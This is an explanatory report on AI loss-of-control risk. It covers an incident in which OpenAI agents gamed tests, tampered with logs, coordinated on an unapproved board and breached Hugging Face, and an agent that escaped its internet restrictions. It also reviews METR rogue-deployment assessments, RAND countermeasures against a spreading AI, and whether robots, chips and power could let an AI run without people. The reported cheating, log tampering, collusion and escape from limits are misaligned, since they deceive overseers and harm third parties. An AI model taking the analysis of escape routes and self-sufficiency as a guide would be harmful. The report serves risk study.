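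The agents were trying to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarised his findings with two METR researchers. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Within four hours, they worked out a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

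OpenAI had chances to notice sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

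The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI was running the agents, so it could have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. But it was slow to find out, and the victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents weren't trying especially hard to hide. They left tens of thousands of messages on a shared board, and a more careful AI might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent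 of one another.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

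The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this, although OpenAI had authorised the agents to run. The agents could do a lot while nobody was actively investigating them, so METR's reassurance applies only after somebody has become suspicious. The reassurance is also short-lived, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also relied on companies that could have left the exercise without public notice.

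### Developers can still press stop

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

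In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

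These pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their systems, even at considerable commercial cost. But these were easy cases. OpenAI controlled the computers, nothing suggests that the models resisted, and few customers depend on a model still in training. If a developer switched off a model that hospitals and banks used every day, they might object strongly, as GPT-4o's users did.

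It also isn't clear who would give the order in an emergency. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommend that developers rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

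### If the AI has already spread

RAND has also examined what the United States could do if containment failed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI that is spreading around the world, threatens an imminent catastrophe, and can survive without human maintainers. He chooses three responses that might work worldwide and that one country might carry out quickly by itself.

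The most targeted way to stop a rogue AI is to use another AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt the rogue AI down and delete it. Either would have to be very good at breaking into computers. People could give the hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for computing power. This approach risks creating a second uncontrolled AI if the restrictions on the hunter are too loose, but tight restrictions might make it too weak to succeed. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but he calls it highly speculative.

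Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Governments could try to disrupt the system that routes traffic, or the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the top level of the directory are in the United States, so Vermeer considers the directory the easier target. But stored copies would keep most of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

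Physically disconnecting the whole internet looks impossible. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Even successfully shutting down the internet wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. It would cut off payments, emergency services and many industrial control systems, and people would have to organise the search for the AI without the internet. A long shutdown could cause much of the disruption that people feared from the AI.

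The last resort is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics without destroying buildings. Vermeer estimates that the strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would therefore take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

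Nobody knows how much damage this would do to the AI. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so the chips in a data centre might survive. The electricity grid is more exposed, so people could destroy their own power supply and still leave much of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

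Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to work reliably. He argues that governments should plan together before a crisis and that prevention matters most. His conclusion is bleak partly because he assumes a formidable AI. One that still needed technicians to keep its power on and replace its chips would be much easier to defeat. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets.

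For the largest AI systems, people could identify many of the targets from satellite images. A small model on a single chip could hide in far more places. It would usually be less capable than the AI systems people could use to search for it, but small models are improving quickly. In the Palisade tests, the Qwen model that ran on one chip had the same success rate as GPT-5.4.

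## What can robots do now?

An AI that couldn't count on people would need robots for physical jobs, such as replacing a failed chip or stopping someone from cutting its power at a circuit breaker. Factories have used robots for about sixty years, but most of them repeat one job that an engineer set up in advance. Several companies now build robots that learn from examples and can attempt many jobs. Roboticists disagree about how close these robots are to replacing people in manual work and what is holding them back.

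### How a general-purpose robot works

A typical general-purpose robot has one or two arms, a few cameras, and sensors that measure the angle of each joint. Its computer runs a vision-language-action model, which turns the camera images, the joint angles and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into commands for the motors.

One of the best-known models is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It uses up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. On most of its robots, it plans one second of movement at a time, divided into 50 steps. The robot carries out the first third to half of that plan, then the model makes a new one from fresh images, so the robot can adjust when a cloth slips or somebody moves a cup.

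These models learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the images and movements. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who describes people recording an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and then training a network to mimic it.

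Somebody has to make those recordings, whereas developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours (over eleven years) of recorded robot movements. Other developers supplement their recordings with data from different robots, videos of people, and pictures from the web. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, report that such material made up 97.6% of the training examples for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. π0.7 also learns from clumsy and failed attempts, which its developers label as such.

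Robots can also practise in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. But friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately, and researchers from Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data isn't enough by itself.

When the model gets stuck, a person can often take over remotely, using the robot's cameras. The recording of what the person did then helps train the next version of the model.

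Older kinds of robot avoid most of these difficulties. A fixed industrial arm can weld the same joint thousands of times because people have arranged for each part to arrive in exactly the right place. Warehouse robots mostly move goods across flat floors. Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that his company Robust AI's warehouse robots work across North America without remote operators. Another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, none of which has to pick up objects.

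Driverless cars cope with much more varied surroundings, but they mainly have to avoid touching things, while a robot with hands has to touch things to be useful. Existing safety standards mostly aim to prevent forceful collisions, so most robots doing this kind of work still need a safety fence or something similar, according to Alt and colleagues. Even the cars get more human help than passengers might think. Brooks counts three groups of people supporting Waymo's taxis: customer agents, staff who send instructions to confused cars, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open.

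### How well they do in tests

The results range from under 5% to over 80%, depending mostly on how much the robot has practised the task it is tested on.

*RoboChallenge* (2025) tested several models on real robots across 30 tasks. On average, the models completed 22% of attempts. The average was 42% on simple picking tasks, 18% on tasks that needed precise positioning, and 8% on tasks with soft objects. These averages include some weak models. π0.5 did much better than the rest after training on examples of the tasks.

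A year later, *WLA³* (2026) reported an average success rate of 81.9% on six tasks with a real robot, even with changes to the lighting, background and object positions. π0.5 scored about 66% in the same test. WLA³'s developers ran the test themselves. Both models had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, so the result is better evidence that they can cope with small changes than that they can do something new. Some of the changes were also fairly mild. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that these models usually cope better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or different starting positions.

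Scores drop sharply on tasks that the models haven't trained on. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models on such tasks, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of them. When something covered or partly hid the target object, success on the physical reasoning tasks fell below 20%. None of the models could keep track of an object that had gone out of sight, because they couldn't use what they had seen earlier. The models had quite different designs but tended to fail in the same ways.

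Some of this may already be out of date. The test didn't include π0.7, which keeps several seconds of past images and does well on memory tasks in its developer's own tests. Physical Intelligence said in March 2026 that its new memory system let robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

Robots often complete part of a task but fail to finish it. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, a model called DreamZero completed only 4.85% of its attempts under familiar conditions but scored 34 out of 100 for progress. The models tested had the most trouble finishing tasks that needed careful control of contact, memory of earlier steps, or a change of approach partway through. In *APT* (2026), robots sometimes failed at the more basic step of picking up an object they hadn't seen before, or picked up the wrong one.

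Running a real robot is slow, so tests like these include few attempts and their results can mislead. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), one older model succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) in familiar conditions and 3 of 40 (8%) in unfamiliar ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot attempting a task that nobody had trained it to do, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The developers hadn't collected any demonstrations of the task and found only a few loosely related recordings in the training data. The robot made a reasonable attempt after some false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the developers could then use those spoken instructions to train it to do the task without coaching.

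The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* quotes a researcher at the company who said that an early version of the air fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, and 95% after she spent half an hour improving how the team explained the task. This is an anecdote from the developer, but if it holds up more generally, an AI that is good at giving instructions could get much more out of an existing robot. The company also says that π0.7 can't yet make toast when simply told to, and needs to be given the steps.

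### Robots doing paid work

A video shows that a robot did something at least once, but showing that it can do a job takes hundreds of attempts with whatever objects turn up. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains that many home demonstrations take place on what are really film sets, with wide walkways, no people and no mess. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which tests eight models on four kinds of robot at several sites, also states that developers have yet to establish reliability in real use.

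Physical Intelligence (2026) has published accounts from two companies whose robots do paid work with π0.6, the model before π0.7. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the folding robots' autonomy at 92% and the packing robots' speed at 165 items an hour.

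Weave measures autonomy as a share of working time, so at 92% a person would be in control for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and at 96.4% for about 17 minutes. These figures are much better than those from the tests above, but the robots were doing one job repeatedly, with models that had trained on that job. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved the number of times people had to step in.

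The companies that measured these results also sell the robots and the model, so they had a strong incentive to choose a favorable day. Still, a robot that packs real orders for a whole shift is past the demonstration stage, although both companies kept remote staff ready to take over.

### Why 99% isn't good enough

Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish it about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. To finish 99% of repairs, the robot would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

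The calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can notice a mistake and try again. If it gets one more attempt at each step, with the same 99% chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the whole repair succeeds about 99% of the time. So recognising errors may matter more than avoiding them. It ought to be easier, too, since the robot only has to judge whether a step worked. But a second attempt doesn't help if the robot bent a pin or dropped the new part down a gap on the first.

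Robots took on packing and laundry first partly because a mistake with one item doesn't affect the others. At 165 items an hour, a robot packs 1,320 items in eight hours. If 1% go wrong, a person has to sort out about 13. A robot with the same error rate would be nearly useless for a long repair in which every step depended on the one before.

### Hands or software?

Brooks ran the AI laboratory at MIT and has built robots for decades. He thinks the methods companies now use to train humanoid robots can't produce human dexterity, for two connected reasons.

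The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the other common type. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says that nobody has made one strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

Human hands also have a very rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

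The second reason is that nobody has the right training data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge collections of examples, and in each case people already had good ways of recording what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent much of the twentieth century working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. We can't record the feeling of a screw starting to bite and play it back, as we can with a voice. The humanoid robot makers Tesla and Figure have said they will train their robots largely on video of people working, which shows where the hands go but not how hard they press.

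Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has a stake in the argument, because investors have asked him why anyone would bother with wheeled robots, which his company Robust AI sells, when humanoids are about to replace them.

Cotra thinks software is a bigger problem for robots than hardware, and believes the same was true of driverless cars. Yudkowsky and Soares also think software lags further behind. Physical Intelligence takes a similar view, but it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells robot software.

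The best evidence for their side is that robots can already do household tasks with crude hands. Robots running π0.7 have two-fingered grippers and no human-like sense of touch, yet they peel vegetables, make espresso and turn shirts inside out. Brooks's September 2025 essay cites fifteen challenges that Holson had set for humanoid robots, all easy for an eight-year-old. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that, after extra training, its latest model had solved a series of similar tasks that are very difficult for robots.

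That was quick, and it suggests Brooks underestimated what cameras and a simple gripper can do. But Holson had already explained that folding towels and T-shirts suits this kind of robot because the task needs little force, the hand only has to open and close, and errors of a centimetre or so don't matter. (He guessed that robots at the time were accurate to within one to three centimetres.) Pushing a stiff connector into a socket behind a bundle of cables is a much harder test, because the socket is hidden from the camera and the robot has to detect by touch whether the plug is going in straight.

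The match experiment can support either side. As Brooks says, the woman got much worse at lighting a match when she couldn't feel her fingertips, but she did light it. A good enough brain can apparently make up for a lot of missing touch by going slowly and looking carefully. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

One way to settle the dispute is to have a skilled person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can do a job that the robot's own software can't, the hands are good enough and the software is the problem. *RoboDojo* (2026) compared ten models with several expert operators on 18 tasks, using the same machines. Each operator had more than 1,500 hours of practice.

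Physical Intelligence similarly had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms folding. The robot succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That matched the success rate of human operators who had folded shirts with another robot but were using this one for the first time. So for this task at least, the software did as well as fairly experienced people, although they would probably have improved with practice on the new arms.

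If the human operator fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a clumsy robot hand or the lack of touch feedback to the operator. To tell these apart, researchers would have to add touch sensors and see whether the success rate rose. Brooks mentions a group at MIT that has started on this. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own, and the robot hand copies their finger movements and records what it touches.

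Cotra and Lee also discussed what would change their minds. Cotra wants to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving and know whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is that nobody has had a good enough reason to pay for it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as driverless cars use lasers and radar because their cameras are worse than eyes.

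At the moment, software seems to limit robots more than their hands do. A better hand wouldn't stop a robot from losing track of an object or picking up the wrong one. If developers fix those faults, hands may become the main limit, especially in repair work.

Robot hands would limit a much more capable AI from the start. The AI in Karnofsky's argument could control existing robots as well as the best human operators can, but software couldn't give a robot a stronger grip or a sense of touch it lacks. The AI could also take over other people's robots, the danger that Vermeer and colleagues describe, but it would still be limited by those robots' hands.

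### How many humanoids there are

Humanoid robots are the most likely to fit into places built for people, but there is little reliable data on how many have been made. Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, an article on a robotics blog, says that manufacturers have shipped more than 15,000. Cotra thought they were making thousands or tens of thousands a year. Neither figure is an official count, and a shipped robot isn't necessarily doing useful work.

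Most of the forecasts come from people who would profit if they came true. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the company's Optimus robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, which earns fees by helping companies raise money, expects a market of $38 billion by 2035, about a thousandth of Musk's figure.

Many humanoids are in laboratories. The Unitree G1, a small walking humanoid from China, is one of the four robots in *RoboColosseum*, and the tests in *WLA³* used a humanoid from another Chinese company, AgiBot. Others appear in shows and promotional videos, and some are on trial in factories. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 1,250 hours on a single repetitive job at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. The forearm was the part that broke most often.

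Fifteen thousand humanoids would be about one for every 230,000 workers in the world. If manufacturers made 10,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would need about twelve years to build 35 million, or one for every hundred workers. That assumes none wore out. Lee's example of a bad robot is one that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

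An AI might need far fewer robots than that, at least at first. Lee accepted that an AI that needed only a thousand could cope with robots that broke down every week by repairing or replacing them. Even a few hundred unreliable humanoids could be valuable inside a single data centre, provided they could do the work.

### The jobs an AI would need done

None of the tests or deployments above covered any of the four jobs in this table in full, so the table lists the closest results. Guarding a building looks the most achievable, because a robot can patrol and raise the alarm without using its hands. Servicing a chipmaking machine looks the furthest off.

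| Job | What it involves | Nearest result so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a server | Finding the faulty machine, unplugging cables, sliding it out and connecting a new one | Robots packed orders for a full shift with people on call (Physical Intelligence); models averaged 18% on precise tasks in 2025 (*RoboChallenge*) | Handling stiff or hidden connectors, and getting through many steps without a costly mistake |
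| Repairing a power line | Working at height, in bad weather, with heavy cables that may be live | A Japanese railway company uses a two-armed machine on overhead lines, but a person controls it; models averaged 8% with soft objects in 2025 (*RoboChallenge*) | Doing the work without an operator, and reaching remote sites |
| Guarding a building | Patrolling, recognising intruders and keeping them out | A language model steered a robot dog on patrol around one room in Palisade's shutdown test | Physically stopping a determined person, and dealing with doors, stairs and flat batteries |
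| Servicing a chip machine | Diagnosing unusual faults, then cleaning, aligning or replacing delicate parts | A robot operated an unfamiliar air fryer when a person coached it (Physical Intelligence) | Much finer precision, a reliable sense of touch, and know-how that technicians haven't written down |

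## Could AI systems maintain and build their own hardware?

Even if robots learned to do all four of those jobs, AI systems would still depend on the mines, factories and power stations behind their chips. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI systems as ones that could keep multiplying without any people, and her definition includes the chips, robots and industry they would need.

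Meeting the definition depends on what people have installed as well as what AI can do. An AI could be able to run every power station and still not meet it if people still ran them. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

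Self-sufficiency is the hardest of three levels. To keep its existing chips running, an AI would need electricity, cooling and working software. To replace chips that failed, it would also need spares and something with hands to fit them. To make new chips, it would need a large part of modern industry. Spares eventually run out, so only an AI that could make chips could last indefinitely. (Cotra points out that it could still grow for a while without new hardware, by making its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips.)

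### From the mine to the data centre

A chip begins as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. A furnace strips out the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until impurities make up less than one part in a billion. Other machines melt the silicon, slowly pull it into a single large crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers. The pots that hold the molten silicon need exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene temporarily closed those mines in 2024.

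A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for the most advanced chips. Each one has more than 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.

A wafer spends about three months in the fab, where machines coat, print and etch it layer by layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), using OECD figures, reports more than 1,000 steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. A single missing input can stop production far downstream. Many of these inputs come from a few firms. For example, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers of wafers, and Japanese companies are important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing.

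Engineers design chips entirely on computers, so an AI could do that stage without physical capability. But the design software has to match a particular fab's manufacturing process, so a design is useless without a working fab that suits it.

| Link | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Drive lorries and drill holes at some large sites | Blasting, maintenance, and most of the work at small mines |
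| Wafer plant | Control the furnaces, then saw and polish the wafers | Cleaning and repairing furnaces, changing worn parts |
| Lithography machine maker | Produce many of the precision parts | Assembling, aligning, installing and servicing the machines |
| Fab | Carry wafers on overhead tracks, process them and measure the results | Repairing and adjusting machines, working out what causes defects |
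| Data centre | Restart failed programs and move work to other chips | Swapping parts, fixing leaks, constructing the building |
| Power station and grid | Adjust output, and shut down if something goes wrong | Handling fuel, maintaining plant, repairing lines |

At every link in the hardware supply chain, machines do most of the routine work, while people make repairs and handle unexpected problems. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people mainly because machines sometimes break. Cotra would like someone to measure how automated the chipmaker TSMC is today.

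The table also leaves out each link's suppliers, and their suppliers. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked who would bother to automate all those obscure parts when there is little profit in each. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of them. She compares this to software, where specialised programs handled arithmetic and chess before language models became able to do coding, conversation and essays at about the same time. This would work if robots became as versatile as language models, but robots' success rates still drop sharply on tasks they haven't trained on.

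### How long existing chips would last

One of the longest public records of chip failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes failure times for more than 30,000 of its graphics processors. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that in a cleaned set of 19,319 processors, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the rest of the machine and 3,093 by a different kind of fault. In total, 22% failed over a record of more than six years (*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, 2025), which is very roughly 4% a year. The count includes only each processor's first failure, and some could presumably have been returned to service.

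Newer chips run under heavier loads. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, faulty processors and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about 9% of the processors failing each year. But software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff.

Some hardware faults can be fixed without physical work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that engineers on Delta, an American supercomputer, respond to a processor error by resetting all the processors in the same computer. An AI could send the same command. The longest-lasting 5% of errors caused 91% of the lost computing time, so the AI would gain most by catching those early.

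An AI could also make its chips last longer by running them cooler. Titan's processors failed sooner at the top of each cabinet than at the bottom, and the statisticians who studied them treat position as a rough guide to temperature. Keeping most chips switched off as spares might be a little less effective than it sounds. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023), which proposes robots for data-centre maintenance, lists repeated switching on and off among the causes of hardware failure.

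In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder full of nitrogen and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years, with nobody able to enter for repairs. Six failed, a rate about an eighth of that in a comparison group on land. So a small data centre can run without maintenance for at least two years, provided somebody else supplies the electricity.

Larger sites that had to last longer would need repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works out how to maintain a data centre in orbit, where permanent staff would be expensive. It cautiously estimates that each megawatt would need 323 to 349 standard maintenance jobs and about three to four tonnes of parts a year. Robots would do most of these jobs, some under remote control. People would handle rare mechanical, fluid and structural failures, faults that are hard to diagnose,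 and anything nobody had installed before.

If a gigawatt site on Earth needed as much work as the orbital design, it would have roughly 900 jobs a day. At an hour each, about 40 robots working around the clock could do them. The comparison is loose, because a satellite has different parts from a data centre on the ground, and the orbital design assumes standard parts that a robot can swap easily, which today's data centres have few of. The supply of parts is a bigger concern than the number of robots, because the site would also use 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of parts a year, and something would have to make and deliver them.

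### How long the power would last

Without people, an AI would probably run short of electricity long before it ran short of chips. Some people say the grid would collapse within days, or two weeks at most. Others say hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels for decades. These claims may both be true, because a grid can collapse while many of its power stations still work.

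The most detailed estimates come from Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an answer to a reader's question on the website The Straight Dope. Una drew on months spent in power station control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators. The figures are informal and about twenty years old.

| Supply | How long it might run unattended | What would stop it |
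|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Alarms every one to three hours, and nobody to push coal onto the conveyor |
| Gas | One to three days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault or check that needs an operator; fuel lasts about 500 days |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | An equipment failure; the reservoir may last for months |
| Most of the US and Canadian grid | Under 24 hours | Plants dropping out one after another |

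A grid fails sooner than its best power stations because supply has to match demand at every moment. When one plant shuts down, the others must make up the difference, and if they can't, their safety systems disconnect them too. In August 2003, a series of fairly small faults shut down more than 265 North American power plants within hours, even though trained staff were trying to stop the shutdowns.

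When Una wrote, coal produced about half of American electricity. It now produces about a sixth, while wind and solar produce far more than they did. Wind and solar farms don't need fuel deliveries, but most of them are designed to follow a working grid and will switch off if it goes down.

IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* reports that in 2020 grid operators feared mass illness among their staff could leave power stations and lines damaged or unusable. EPRI (2020), an American research institute for the power industry, lists maintenance workers, chemists, fuel handlers, engineers and managers among the staff that plants treated as essential. Some plants had these workers live apart from everyone else to avoid infection.

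Power grids mostly coped with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports no major disruption in Canada, although demand in Ontario fell by about 10% and operators had to reduce generation to match. The review calls the loss of institutional knowledge a devastating risk if enough workers die. CIGRE's *Rethinking power grid resilience* adds that refuelling and maintenance rely on supply chains that a pandemic can interrupt. But essential staff kept working throughout, so 2020 doesn't show how long a grid would last without them.

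The evidence therefore supports the pessimists about an unattended grid, but it is much less decisive about a grid run by an AI. An AI that controlled the computers could respond to many of the alarms, cut power to homes and offices, and separate a few reliable power stations and data centres from the rest of the grid. Una thinks human operators with enough warning could do something similar. They could then run nuclear plants for perhaps a year, make the coal on site last six months or more by reducing output, and run hydroelectric plants until an essential part wore out.

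Una's operators could also drive a bulldozer or replace a bearing. An AI would need robots for that, or a site that rarely needed such work. A dam with a data centre beside it looks like the best choice, and a few dozen competent robots might keep it running for years. A coal plant would be a poor choice even with good robots, since something would have to keep mining and delivering the coal.

### Small sites and scavenged parts

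An AI could also run on solar panels instead of the grid. Most home systems shut down in a blackout to protect people repairing the lines, but a competent electrician can rewire them. The panels typically last 25 to 30 years, though the batteries and the electronics that convert the current usually wear out sooner.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast a fully automated economy could grow, gives useful figures for one server with eight processors. It draws about 12 kilowatts, and on one estimate of the brain's computing power, it could do the thinking of about 30 people. (That estimate is extremely uncertain. Its plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.)

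If solar panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, running a 12-kilowatt server around the clock takes 60 kilowatts of panels, which would cover about 300 square metres, slightly more than a tennis court. Getting through a 16-hour night would take the batteries of about three electric cars, and a cloudy week would take more. One server could therefore run on solar power almost anywhere. A gigawatt data centre would need about 25 square kilometres of panels on the same assumptions, so an AI that depended on a site that size couldn't quickly move it off the grid.

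An AI would have plenty of chips to scavenge. The large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, enough for roughly ten million processors. If an AI kept only 100,000 of them running and lost 9% a year, as Meta's figures suggest, it would use 9,000 spares a year. The remaining processors would cover more than a thousand years of losses, though corrosion and decay in storage would ruin them sooner. Power supplies, pumps, storage drives or the robots themselves would probably run out before the chips did.

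The robots are the weakest part of the plan, because each improvised robot would probably be a little cruder than the one that built it, and the original would meanwhile be wearing out. In the optimistic version, one robot builds a second from car parts and old motors, the two build two more, and so on. Nobody has tried this. Starting with a thousand factory-made robots would be much safer than starting with one, since they could repair each other, but robots don't yet do such repairs routinely. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies that engineers still have to develop.

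If the robots lasted long enough, the AI could try to make chips by simpler methods than ours. Chipmakers use methods that produce huge numbers of chips cheaply, which an AI with decades to spare might not need to do. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. This takes far longer for each wafer, but the machines are much easier to build than ASML's. The AI would still need most of the supply chain, including pure silicon, dozens of chemicals and very clean rooms.

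AI Impacts argues that an AI would doom itself by killing the people who maintain it. The argument is therefore strong for an AI that runs only in today's giant data centres, but weaker for one that had first set up a small site with its own power and a few hundred good robots. That AI might survive for decades without being able to make chips, although it would be gambling heavily on machinery that nobody had tested for so long.

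### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI with a complete fab and every textbook might still lack the tacit knowledge to run the fab. This is why Lee guesses that restarting the fabs without their workers could take decades.

Under Intel's Copy Exactly policy, a new fab reproduces an existing one as closely as possible, because engineers can't always tell which details matter. TSMC delayed production at its first advanced fab in Arizona by about a year, which it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab then reportedly worked about as well as those in Taiwan. So people can pass on tacit knowledge within a few years, but in this case experts were there to teach it.

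Cotra's first reply to Lee was that AI systems may already have learned the work on the job, which depends on companies having a reason to train them. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and she expects strong pressure to expand production and move it to other countries. Collier added that discussions of making chips in the US always run into a shortage of people with the right training. Lee agreed that new fabs would be very profitable but wasn't sure automation would make them easier to build, since the expertise itself may be what is missing.

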